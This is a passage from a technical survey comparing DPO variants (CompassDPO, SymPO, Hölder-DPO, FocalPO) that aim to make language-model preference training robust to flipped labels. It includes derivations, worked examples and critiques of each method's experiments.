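Dr. DPO applies one formula to every pair, while wDPO, which first appeared in March 2026, treats the most suspicious pairs separately. It corrects a few labels that the model strongly contradicts and caps the loss of more ambiguous pairs. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised and renamed version of wDPO. It uses the margin to decide which pairs to act on, without an outside reward model.

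The revision replaces outright label correction with loss mixing. In its simplest form, mixing applies cDPO's loss to selected pairs, with a mixing share m in place of the assumed flip rate. For a pair at g = −3, the gradient weight is 0.95 with no mixing, 0.45 with m = 0.5, and −0.05 with m = 1, which fully corrects the label. Full correction has nearly the same effect as removing the pair, because the model already fits the corrected label. If the original label was right, correcting it mainly loses the original gradient weight of 0.95, as trimming does.

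Liu and colleagues limit how much mixing the method may do and start it only after a warm-up, since every margin begins at zero.

The second part is winsorizing, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a cutoff value. For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 6, the mean is 1.42. Trimming the largest loss lowers the mean to 0.28, and winsorizing it to 0.5 lowers the mean to 0.32. But training uses only the gradient of the loss, and a loss held at a fixed cap has zero gradient. With a cap of 2, a pair with g below −1.85 contributes no gradient, as if it had been dropped for that step.

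Liu and colleagues use a soft cap so that hard but correct examples still contribute. Whether a soft cap makes the loss redescending depends on its shape. Counting only a fifth of the loss above 2 leaves a weight of 0.2 at g = −10 and at every lower margin. Replacing the loss above 2, x, with log(1 + x) gives a weight of 0.47 at g = −3 and 0.11 at g = −10. This weight keeps falling toward zero as the margin decreases, although the loss is unbounded.

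Liu and colleagues tested the method on four base models, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safe and helpful answers, and safety benchmarks unlike the training data. They report consistent gains over DPO and its robust variants, especially with deliberately flipped labels. The method's win rate on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set was 90.2%, but that score alone doesn't show how much mixing and capping each contributed. A safety dataset also favors both techniques, because the margins of clean and flipped pairs should separate early if harmful answers are easy to tell from harmless ones.

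## SymPO: losses under which random label flips cancel out

With β′ = 1, Dr. DPO has the same best fit as the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^g). Nishimori and colleagues arrive at the sigmoid loss by looking for losses whose best fit doesn't change under random label flips, and they show that symmetric losses have this property. Their method, symmetric preference optimization (SymPO), keeps DPO's margin g and replaces −log σ(g) with a symmetric loss. The user doesn't have to know the flip rate, choose a share of pairs to drop or tune a parameter like β′.

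### Why the flips cancel

For a symmetric loss ℓ, the sum ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is a constant, K. Take any model and a pair whose correct label gives the margin g. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the loss is ℓ(g). With probability ε a flip turns g into −g, and the loss is ℓ(−g), or K − ℓ(g). The expected loss is therefore

(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + ε[K − ℓ(g)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) + εK.

Averaging over all pairs gives

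loss on flipped labels = (1 − 2ε) × loss on clean labels + εK.

The last term is the same for every model, and 1 − 2ε is positive when ε is below one half. Random flips therefore don't change which of two models has the lower average loss, so the model that fits best on clean labels also fits best on flipped ones. For the sigmoid loss, K is 1, so if 20% of labels are flipped, two models with clean losses of 0.10 and 0.30 have losses of 0.26 and 0.38.

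By the same algebra, putting a symmetric loss such as SymPO's into rDPO's formula gives [ℓ(g) − εK]/(1 − 2ε), which is the original loss rescaled and shifted. The correction therefore affects training only through the step size. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) also proves, as a converse, that only symmetric losses rank all models, including models with randomized scores, in the same order on clean and flipped labels at every flip rate.

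DPO's loss is partly symmetric. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label. For DPO the split is

−log σ(g) = −g/2 + log(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2)).

Flips multiply the first term by 1 − 2ε, which weakens its upward push on the margin, but they don't change the second term, which pulls the margin toward zero. With unanimous preferences and 20% flips, the two terms balance at a margin of 1.39, the same optimum derived earlier from the gradient weights.

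This bias weakens DPO's preferences without reversing them, as long as the model can fit any preference and has unlimited data. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the preferences keep their direction under every loss whose best fit favors the majority's choice, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO's loss is one of them.

Symmetry helps when models are less flexible, because the flips cancel out for any set of models being compared, and the best fit in that set stays the same. This isn't true of the logistic loss. Long and Servedio showed in 2010 that there are datasets which a linear model can fit perfectly, but on which any amount of random flipping reduces the same model, trained with the logistic loss, to guessing. Even with a symmetric loss, the best fit may be poor. If a network fits clean labels badly under the sigmoid loss,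 its best fit on flipped labels is equally bad. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees assume the model can represent any function, so they don't cover a restricted class such as neural networks.

### Noise that leans one way

Annotators' errors may be biased, so Nishimori and colleagues allow one flip rate for labels that favor the first response listed and another for labels that favor the second. Their motivating example is an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality.

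The SymPO paper argues that, in paired data, noise that flips one label more often than the other is equivalent to uniform noise. The margin changes sign when the two responses are swapped, so swapping them and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. Doing this to a random half of the pairs therefore has no effect on training, but it spreads the errors evenly over both labels. In the paper's example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. Labels that favor it never flip, and the others flip half the time, so the uniform rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Liang and colleagues had already made the same point in a sentence, without a proof.

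However, the proof only averages the two rates over the whole dataset, and the cancellation needs the rates to be even within each pair. That requires the listing order to be random. Suppose GPT-4's response always comes first, and that careful annotators would prefer it 40% of the time. Labels in its favor never flip, and 40% of the labels against it do. GPT-4's response then wins

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%

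of the labels. Swapping the order doesn't help, because 64% of the labels still favor that response wherever it stands, and a symmetric loss will teach the model the wrong preference.

If the annotator instead leans toward whichever response comes first, and the order is random, both directions have a flip rate of 20%. GPT-4's response then wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of the labels, and the model learns the right preference. The equivalence therefore covers a bias toward the first answer when the order is random, but not the favoritism that Nishimori and colleagues describe. Favoritism does less harm where people agree, and it can't overturn a unanimous preference if both flip rates are below one half.

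Flip rates that vary by pair, which Nishimori and colleagues do not analyze, cause a related problem. If each pair x has its own flip rate ε_x, the factor 1 − 2ε_x moves inside the average, and each pair counts in proportion to it. A pair with a 40% flip rate then counts a third as much as one with a 20% rate. A flexible model with unlimited data still learns the right preference for each pair, but a limited one will fit pairs that are easy to label better than those that are hard to label. Where ε_x exceeds one half, as in the flips that *When Human Preferences Flip* simulated, the factor turns negative and training favors the wrong response.

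### The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses

A symmetric loss has the same slope at g and −g, as differentiating ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = K shows. It therefore gives the same gradient weight to a pair that the model ranks as labeled and a pair that it ranks against the label by the same margin. The table gives the weights for the three losses that Nishimori and colleagues consider.

| Loss | Formula | g = 0 | g = ±0.5 | g = ±3 | g = ±10 |
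|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^g) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.045 | 0.00005 |
| Ramp | ½ − g/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unhinged loss, 1 − g, is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − g), without the floor at zero. It is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaling and shifting. Symmetry means that ℓ(g) = K − ℓ(−g), and if ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave. ℓ is then both convex and concave, so it must be a straight line. A line that isn't flat falls below zero somewhere, so a symmetric loss that never goes negative, such as the sigmoid or the ramp, cannot be convex.

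Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe these as two ways of resisting flips. The sigmoid and ramp losses reduce the push from disputed pairs, which are more likely to have wrong labels. The unhinged loss keeps up the push from pairs the model already fits, so the clean majority always outweighs the flips. In the 1,000-pair example, at a margin of 3, the 800 clean pairs push the margin up with a total weight of 36 under the sigmoid loss, and the 200 flipped pairs push it down with a total weight of 9. Under the unhinged loss, the totals are 800 and 200. The flips carry 20% of the weight under both losses, the same as their share of the data, compared with 83% under DPO.

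### From the right ranking to a better model

A symmetric loss can show which response is better but not by how much, so Nishimori and colleagues ask whether the ranking alone is enough to improve a language model. They call a learned reward rank-preserving if a response with a higher true reward always has a higher learned reward. In DPO the learned reward of a response is β log u, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so a model is rank-preserving if u is larger for better responses.

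Any such model has a higher average reward than the reference model. The factor u averages 1 over the reference model's responses, because the trained model's probabilities sum to one. Draw two responses independently from the reference model, with true rewards R and R′ and factors u and u′. The gain in average reward from training is

½ × average of (R − R′)(u − u′).

If u rises with the reward, the product is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two rewards differ. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, for an average reward of 0.7. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.6, 1.2 and 1.7 makes them 30%, 36% and 34%, and the average rises to 1.04. RLHF's best model also raises the average, since it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with the learned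 reward.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that the learned reward preserves the ranking of responses, assuming unlimited data and a nonzero chance that any two possible responses appear as a pair. Real datasets usually compare only two of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt, so the ranking of nearly all responses depends on how the model generalizes. The theorem also covers every classification-calibrated loss, meaning one whose best fit favors the majority's choice. This property is weaker than calibration, which also recovers the probability. DPO's loss is classification-calibrated, and random flips don't change which response the majority prefers. The same assumptions therefore guarantee an improvement for plain DPO on flipped labels, so the theorem gives no reason to choose SymPO over it.

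The theorem fails for the unhinged loss, although Nishimori and colleagues include it. Raising only the best response's reward drives the average loss toward minus infinity, whatever the order of the other responses, so even an arbitrarily low loss doesn't mean that the ranking is right.

### What symmetry costs

Suppose a share p of the labels favors a response, and write w(g) for the gradient weight. The average loss is lowest where the two groups of labels balance, at

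p · w(g) = (1 − p) · w(−g).

A calibrated loss has its best fit at σ(g) = p, which is the same as p/(1 − p) = e^g. The two conditions together require

w(−g) = e^g · w(g).

A calibrated loss must therefore weight a pair at margin −3 about 20 times as heavily as a pair at margin 3. DPO does this, with weights of 0.953 and 0.047. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) derives a general formula for the probability that corresponds to a margin g under a given loss, w(−g)/[w(−g) + w(g)], where w(g) is the weight on a pair at margin g. For a symmetric loss, the formula gives one half at every margin, so the margin contains no information about probability.

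Capping the loss doesn't fix this. The squared error σ(−g)² is calibrated, never exceeds 1 and is redescending. Its weights are 0.086 at g = −3 and 0.0043 at g = 3, again a ratio of 20, so in the 1,000-pair example the flipped pairs account for 83% of the total weight, as they do under DPO. With either loss, the fitted σ(g) settles at 0.8 on those labels.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, compared such losses by training small neural networks on 1,000 examples with corrupted labels. Of the examples labeled positive, 65% were truly positive, as were 45% of those labeled negative. On a spam-filtering dataset, the sigmoid loss reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 80.9% and the unhinged loss 84.1%. The logistic loss reached 72.6%, and a version of the squared error described above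 reached 73.6%.

A symmetric loss has the same best fit for a narrow majority as for a near-unanimous one. With equal weights at g and −g, the net push on a margin is (2p − 1)w(g). If p is above one half, this is positive wherever w(g) is positive. Under the sigmoid loss the margin therefore keeps growing, which pushes the model toward certainty whether the preference is 51–49 or 99–1. The ramp loss is flat from a margin of 1 upward, so any margin of at least 1 is a best fit for any p above one half.

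The strength of a preference matters because the margin determines how far the language model moves. With β = 0.1, DPO's best fit to a 60–40 preference is a margin of 0.41, which multiplies the odds of the favored response over the other by about 58. A margin of 3 multiplies those odds by about 10 trillion. Such certainty does little harm if the other 40% of labels are mistakes, but it is harmful if they come from people with a different view.

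A loss calibrated to the observed labels also fails to recover the true preference strength, as Reid and Williamson show, because flips change the label proportions it fits. The flip likelihood recovers the strength, but only if the user knows the flip rate. With ε = 0.2, the flip likelihood gives flipped pairs 46% of the weight at a margin of 3, and their share approaches one half as the margin grows but never exceeds it. A user who doesn't know the flip rate can at least recover the ranking with a symmetric loss.

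### Small gradients at large margins

Like other redescending losses, the sigmoid and ramp losses also give less weight to correct labels that conflict with the model's current preference, which can slow learning. The ramp loss gives such a pair no weight once g falls below −1. The average update never points in the wrong direction, because (2p − 1)w(g) never has the wrong sign at any margin, a property that Dr. DPO lacks when β′ is below 1. But if updates from other pairs push a group of pairs to a strongly negative margin, the group may stay there. The losses are also non-convex, so training can settle at a point that isn't the best fit.

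Image classification has shown the same weakness. The counterpart of the sigmoid loss there, the mean absolute error, resists wrong labels well but trains slowly and often does worse than the logistic loss on clean data. Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose mixing it with the unhinged loss. A sum of symmetric losses is itself symmetric, so the flips still cancel. For two classes, an equal mixture has the gradient weight

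0.25 + σ(g)σ(−g),

which is 0.50 at g = 0 and never falls below 0.25. ROPO combines the sigmoid loss with DPO's loss instead, which also keeps some weight on disputed pairs but gives up exact cancellation.

The choice of loss matters less at the start of training. Every pair begins at g = 0, and near that point DPO's loss and the symmetric losses are all close to straight lines, so apart from step size they give nearly the same updates. Similarly, Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that with enough regularization, which keeps margins small, the logistic loss gives the same solution as the unhinged loss and resists label flips equally well.

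### A test on handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on pairs of images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, using the digit as the reward. They drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so a 2 beat a 1 with probability 73%, and then flipped up to 40% of them. They trained a small image-recognition network on 10,000 such pairs for 100 epochs to score single images. This was a test of reward learning, so the margin is the difference between two scores, with no reference model. The table gives the network's accuracy at picking the larger digit in 1,000 test pairs, averaged over five runs.

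| Accuracy (%) | Logistic (as in DPO) | Hinge | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% flips | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 |
| 10% flips | 80.8 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 |
| 20% flips | 73.9 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| 30% flips | 66.2 | 66.5 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 |
| 40% flips | 58.3 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 |

At 40% flips, the sigmoid and ramp losses were 10 to 13 points ahead of the logistic loss. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.6 points for all three, so the lead is clear, but the 2-point gap between sigmoid and ramp could be chance. The two symmetric losses were also slightly ahead without added flips. If all digits are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model labels the smaller digit as preferred in about 9% of pairs, so even the unflipped labels contained upsets that a network could memorize in 100 epochs. A shorter run might have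 narrowed the gap. The test didn't include rDPO or the flip likelihood, so we can't tell from it whether symmetric losses do better than a correction that uses the right flip rate.

Performance with the sigmoid loss still fell 22 points between 0% and 40% flips, although flips don't change its best fit in theory. The theory assumes unlimited data, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. With 10,000 pairs, the measured loss also varies randomly with which pairs are sampled. Flips multiply the differences in loss between good and bad models by 1 − 2ε but don't shrink this variation. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that, for the sigmoid loss, the share of wrongly ranked pairs exceeds the lowest possible share by at most twice the model's excess loss on clean labels. An excess loss of 0.01 on clean labels allows at most 2 extra points of ranking errors. The same excess measured on labels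 with 40% flips corresponds to 0.05 on clean labels, which allows up to 10 points.

The unhinged loss did worst on clean labels, apparently because it is linear in the scores. The network clipped scores to between −20 and 20, so the loss is lowest when every image is at one end of that range. Digits from 5 to 9 win more often than they lose and go to the top, and digits from 0 to 4 go to the bottom. Such a network ranks a pair correctly if the two digits come from different halves, which is true of 50 of the 90 ordered pairs, and is right half the time on the other 40. Its accuracy would be (50 + 20)/90, or 77.8%, close to the 77.7% in the table. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also found that the unhinged loss did poorly with image-recognition networks, and suspected that its lack of a lower bound was the cause. Nishimori and colleagues tested only the sigmoid and ramp losses on language models,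 where their lead over DPO was much smaller than on the digits.

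## Hölder-DPO: fitting preferences with a power divergence

Hölder-DPO starts from the view of DPO as a fit between the labels and the model's probabilities σ(g), whereas SymPO starts from how random label flips affect the average loss. Fujisawa and colleagues, who presented Hölder-DPO at NeurIPS in 2025, change how training measures the misfit by replacing DPO's Kullback-Leibler divergence with one from the Hölder family. Their theory concerns the divergence itself, but their code approximates part of it. At the default setting, this approximation makes the loss symmetric, like SymPO's.

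### A family of divergences

Let p(y) be the share of labels with outcome y, and q(y) the model's probability for that outcome. The Hölder divergence has a constant γ > 0 and depends on two sums over all possible outcomes:

A = Σ p(y) q(y)^γ and B = Σ q(y)^(1+γ).

A function φ combines them into a score,

S(p‖q) = φ(A/B) · B,

and the divergence is S(p‖q) − S(p‖p). The function φ(h) must equal −1 at h = 1 and never fall below −h^(1+γ). Since S(p‖p) depends only on the data, training minimizes S(p‖q).

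Different choices of φ give different divergences. With φ(h) = γ − (1+γ)h, the score is γB − (1+γ)A, which corresponds to the density power divergence that Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998. With φ(h) = −h^(1+γ), the score has the same minimizer as the γ-divergence, which is also used in robust statistics. The family is defined to include the Kullback-Leibler divergence at γ = 0, so it also includes DPO.

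Both alternatives resist outliers because the data enter only through A, where each observation contributes q^γ. When γ = 2, an observation with model probability 0.001 contributes only a millionth, whereas its DPO loss is 6.9. *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (2022) makes the same argument for the γ-divergence and ordered ratings, showing that an extreme enough outlier contributes almost nothing to the objective.

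At γ = 1 the density power divergence is the sum of squared differences between p and q. Suppose annotators split 80–20 on a pair, as in the earlier comparison of model probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.19 for a model that predicts 0.5, and 0.43 for a model that predicts 0.99. The density power divergences are 0.18 and 0.07 respectively, so the overconfident model fits better than the undecided one under this measure.

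Fujisawa and colleagues choose the density power divergence over the γ-divergence because the density power divergence also yields an estimate of the flip rate. They count f-DPO among earlier attempts at robustness, but f-DPO changes only the penalty for departing from the reference model, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

### The factor σ(g)^γ

The main theorem about Hölder-DPO multiplies DPO's gradient weight by σ(g)^γ, so that the influence of a flipped pair is proportional to

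σ(g)^γ · σ(−g).

With γ = 2, this weight is 0.002 at g = −3 and about 2 billionths at g = −10. The influence therefore redescends if the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and don't change too abruptly. Dr. DPO's weight has the same form, with 1/β′ in place of γ.

The proof has a gap. The gradient of the score has one part from A and one from B. According to a lemma in the paper, each part must be zero at the best fit, but only their sum has to be zero. For example, when the model exactly fits a pair with an 80–20 preference and γ = 2, the two parts are 0.096 and −0.096, leaving out a shared constant factor.

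The gap matters because flipped pairs replace some of the clean ones. When a share ε of the data is flipped, the clean pairs' contribution to A is multiplied by 1 − ε, while B stays the same. This shifts the fit even if the flipped pairs contribute nothing, so part of the influence remains however implausible the flips are. Fujisawa and colleagues address this shift separately with a scaling factor for the share of clean data, which they also use to estimate the flip rate.

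### What the tail-contamination assumption demands

An influence function describes the effect of a very small share of flips. To cover shares of 20% or more, Fujisawa and colleagues make an assumption they call tail contamination. It requires that some setting θ* of the model's parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities exactly, and that near θ* the average of σ(g)^γ over the flipped pairs is close to zero, so the flips contribute almost nothing to A.

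That holds only if annotators nearly always agree. Suppose a share P of careful annotators prefers the first response, and the model has learned P exactly. With γ = 2, the average of σ(g)² is 1 − 3P(1 − P) for correct labels and P(1 − P) for flipped labels.

| True preference | Average σ(g)², correct labels | Average σ(g)², flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 99–1 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 90–10 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
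| 80–20 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 60–40 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

A perfect model can barely distinguish a flipped label from a correct one on a 60–40 pair. Raising γ doesn't help, because it shrinks the averages for both kinds of label. At γ = 8 the averages are 0.010 for correct labels and 0.007 for flipped ones, so flipped labels are close to zero in absolute terms but still contribute more than two thirds as much as correct ones.

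Luo and colleagues prove a related limit on detecting flipped labels. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of having been flipped, and someone who knows the pair's true margin d has to use that one label to guess whether it was. The best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Correctly classifying every label in a dataset of n pairs as flipped or not takes margins of about log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 pairs.

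The assumption also describes the end of training. Every pair starts at σ(g) = 0.5, where flipped and correct labels contribute equally, so the theory doesn't explain how the model gets near θ* from there. That depends on the gradient weights during training, which come from the loss in the code.

### From the divergence to the code

The density power score is γB − (1+γ)A. Averaging σ(g)^γ over the dataset estimates A. For B, Fujisawa and colleagues treat σ(g) as a density over whole data points, each made up of a prompt and two responses, so B becomes an integral that nobody can compute. They replace it with an average over the observed pairs. The loss for one pair is then

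−(1+γ)σ(g)^γ + γσ(g)^(1+γ).

The method's code page, *HolderDPO* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), gives the same formula as a drop-in replacement for the DPO loss. The replacement loss is bounded between −1 and 0 for every margin.

Fujisawa and colleagues call the approximation coarse and suggest importance sampling as a possible improvement, though they note that choosing a sampling distribution is difficult for language models. However, σ(g) is the probability of a label for a given pair, and a comparison has only two possible labels, so B for that pair is σ(g)^(1+γ) + σ(−g)^(1+γ) and needs no sampling. The published loss keeps only the term for the observed label.

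Its gradient weight follows from the slope of the logistic function, σ(g)σ(−g). The first term of the loss contributes γ(1+γ)σ(g)^γ σ(−g), and the second takes away the same expression multiplied by σ(g). What remains is

γ(1+γ) · σ(g)^γ · σ(−g)².

Apart from the constant, this is the theorem's weight multiplied by another σ(−g). The extra factor changes little at g = −3, where it is 0.95. At g = 3 it is 0.05, so the clean pairs the model has already learned lose most of their weight.

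This version redescends, although the theorem's proof has a gap. Both terms now average over the same pairs, so the total gradient on clean data is zero at the best fit. The influence of a flipped pair is therefore proportional to the weight above, which goes to zero as g falls.

### What γ does

The weights at g and −g differ by the factor

w(−g)/w(g) = e^((2−γ)g),

which determines what the loss learns. If a share s of the labels favors a response, and γ is below 2, the margin settles at

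log[s/(1−s)] / (2−γ).

The table applies this to the 1,000 pairs with 200 flipped labels, where s = 0.8. The last row gives the exact loss, which includes both terms of B.

| Loss | g = 3 | g = 0 | g = −3 | Flips' share of weight at a margin of 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.953 | 83% | 0.80 |
| Weight in the theorem, γ = 2 | 0.043 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 1% | no finite optimum |
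| Published loss, γ = 1 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.086 | 83% | 0.80 |
| Published loss, γ = 2 | 0.012 | 0.38 | 0.012 | 20% | no finite optimum |
| Published loss, γ = 4 | 0.037 | 0.31 | 0.0001 | under 0.1% | no finite optimum |
| Exact loss, γ = 2 | 0.013 | 0.75 | 0.258 | 83% | 0.80 |

At γ = 1 the published loss is σ(−g)² − 1, which is the squared error (Brier score) minus a constant. The previous section showed that this loss is calibrated, so it fits the flipped labels as faithfully as DPO does.

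At γ = 2, the default, the weight is 6σ(g)²σ(−g)², which is the same for g and −g. The loss, −3σ(g)² + 2σ(g)³, is symmetric because its values at g and −g add up to −1. Random flips therefore cancel out, as they do for the sigmoid loss. They get 20% of the weight in the example, whereas the theorem's weight would give them only 1%.

Like other symmetric losses, the published loss at γ = 2 pushes the model toward certainty in the majority preference, however small the majority. This push fades faster than under the sigmoid loss, because each pair's weight is proportional to the square of its weight under that loss. At a margin of 3 in either direction, a pair has 3% of the weight it had at the start of training, compared with 18% under the sigmoid loss, so disputed labels, whether flipped or correct, have even less effect.

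Above 2, a flipped pair counts for less than a clean pair at the same distance from zero. The danger, as with Dr. DPO when β′ is below 1, is that a wrong early opinion can lock in. If a group of similar pairs shares one margin g, and 80% of its labels are right, the average update raises the margin only while

g > −1.39/(γ − 2).

Training strengthens the wrong preference below the threshold, which is −0.69 at γ = 4 and −0.23 at γ = 8. With 40% of the labels flipped, the threshold at γ = 8 is −0.07, just below the starting point of zero.

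When γ is below 1, the published loss fits preferences that are too weak. At γ = 0.5, if 80% of a pair's labels favor one response, the fitted probability of preferring that response is 0.72. As γ approaches zero, the loss, suitably rescaled, becomes −log σ(g) + σ(g), and its best-fitting margin is half of DPO's. The code therefore doesn't reduce to DPO at γ = 0, although the divergence does.

### The exact loss for two outcomes

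With both terms of B, the density power loss for a comparison is

−(1+γ)σ(g)^γ + γ[σ(g)^(1+γ) + σ(−g)^(1+γ)].

Computing it takes no extra runs of the model, because σ(−g) is 1 − σ(g). *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) uses a shifted and rescaled version of the same score to train next-token prediction, summing over all possible tokens. The paper proves that the lowest expected score equals the true distribution's Tsallis entropy, which generalizes ordinary entropy. With that shift and scaling, the loss becomes −log σ(g) as γ approaches zero, so the exact version does recover DPO.

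The gradient weight of the exact loss is

γ(1+γ) · σ(g)σ(−g)² · [σ(g)^(γ−1) + σ(−g)^(γ−1)].

The last bracket is the same for g and −g, so w(−g)/w(g) = e^g and the loss is calibrated for every γ. At γ = 2 the bracket equals 1 and the loss is three times the squared error, minus 1.

The exact loss therefore fits the flips. Although it is redescending, its minimum on the example is at 0.8, the same as DPO's. Any divergence is smallest when the model matches the data, flips included. Power divergences protect against outliers that the model cannot match. For instance, a bell curve can't cover a few distant points without fitting the rest of the data badly, so the best fit leaves them out. But a single comparison has two outcomes and one free probability, so a model can match a 20% share of flips exactly by predicting 0.8.

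A language model has somewhat less freedom than this because similar pairs share parameters, so discounting a few implausible labels may help. The benefit was small in Charoenphakdee and colleagues' spam-filtering test, where a version of the squared error barely beat the logistic loss.

The published loss thus resists random flips because the approximation drops this term. With the term restored, the best fit would be the same as DPO's. Luo and colleagues compare the guarantees of robust DPO methods and credit Hölder-DPO with bounding the effect of outliers, but not with recovering the true preferences.

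### Film reviews

Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review test that Chowdhury and colleagues used for rDPO. They again trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels and trained each method for three epochs, with β = 0.1 and γ = 2.

Over ten random seeds, Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. The other methods stopped improving early in training while Hölder-DPO kept improving, as would be expected of a loss that resists memorization.

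With 40% of the labels flipped, the average reward also depended on γ. It was 0.90 at γ = 1, where the loss is calibrated, and between 0.94 and 0.96 for γ from 2 to 8, where the unflipped majority outweighs the flipped labels. Lock-in, which is a risk at high γ, didn't appear, perhaps because positive and negative reviews are so easy to tell apart that the margins rise together from the first updates.

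Chowdhury and colleagues reported a reward of 0.99 for rDPO at the same flip rate, higher than any reward in these tests. Their run was about half as long, which favors rDPO, so the ranking of the two methods on this task may depend on training length.

### Dialogue

The main dialogue test used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dataset in which GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred responses. It has 42,500 training pairs and 2,310 test prompts. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels and trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Microsoft's 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2. A judge compared each trained model's response with the preferred one in the dataset. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models. With Phi-2, it was the only method to pass 50%, which would mean its responses were slightly better than GPT-4's.

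The paper labels these scores as GPT-4 win rates, but its appendix lists the judge as gpt-4.1-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 series. The same model judged every method, so their ranking may still hold. But the scores aren't comparable with win rates from other papers that used GPT-4 as the judge, and a narrow win over GPT-4's responses is weaker evidence when the judge is a much smaller model.

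Golden HH also suits the tail-contamination assumption unusually well. GPT-4's responses differ clearly from the originals they are paired with, so a model can learn the difference quickly and a flipped label soon stands out. Flipped labels are harder to spot in ordinary preference data, where the two responses are similar in quality.

For larger models, Fujisawa and colleagues used OASST1, which has 18,000 messages from conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of the training labels flipped. To save memory, they trained only a small set of added parameters and stored the models at reduced precision.

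| Win rate (%), 40% flips | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 58.0 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 63.1 |
| NeMo-12B | 60.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 | 64.7 |

Hölder-DPO beat DPO by about 5 points and Dr. DPO by less than 3. The results table doesn't include the variation between runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain, and small batches may have worsened Dr. DPO's results.

None of these tests includes the sigmoid loss or any other symmetric loss as a baseline. At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO and the sigmoid loss have the same best fit for any single pair and differ only in that Hölder-DPO's weights fade faster. Comparisons with DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO can't show whether this faster fading, or anything else in the Hölder construction, improves on the simpler sigmoid loss.

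### Earlier losses that redescend

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier method redescends, based on five losses: DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. The claim holds for the first four but, as shown earlier, fails for Dr. DPO.

Redescending losses also existed outside the five. One is the plain sigmoid loss, which statisticians and machine learning researchers had studied for classification long before DPO. Nishimori and colleagues applied it to preference training in May 2025, the month the Hölder-DPO paper appeared. Another is the flip likelihood, which Luo and colleagues trace to Copas's 1988 work on logistic regression. Hölder-DPO's contribution is therefore narrower, in that it brought influence functions into the design of DPO losses and made redescending an explicit goal.

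FocalPO preceded it by four months. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, were not trying to resist flipped labels. They started from a finding that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model misranks before training, even though it gives those pairs the most weight. They concluded that the weight was wasted and adapted the focal loss, a loss from computer vision that concentrates on hard examples, to do the opposite. Their loss multiplies DPO's by a power of the fitted probability:

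−σ(g)^γ · log σ(g).

FocalPO's gradient weight is σ(g)^γ σ(−g)[1 + γ log σ(g)], where the last factor comes from differentiating the power. With γ = 0.05, the value used in all the main tests, the weight is 0.47 at g = 0, peaks at 0.71 near g = −2.25 and falls to 0.30 at g = −10. It tends to zero as g falls further, so FocalPO redescends too.

The weight turns negative below about g = −20, where its last factor changes sign, so training pushes the model further from the label there. Such margins are rare, and FocalPO stays close to DPO at moderate margins. In the 1,000-pair example, flips account for 79% of the weight at a margin of 3, and the fitted probability settles at 0.82 instead of 0.80.

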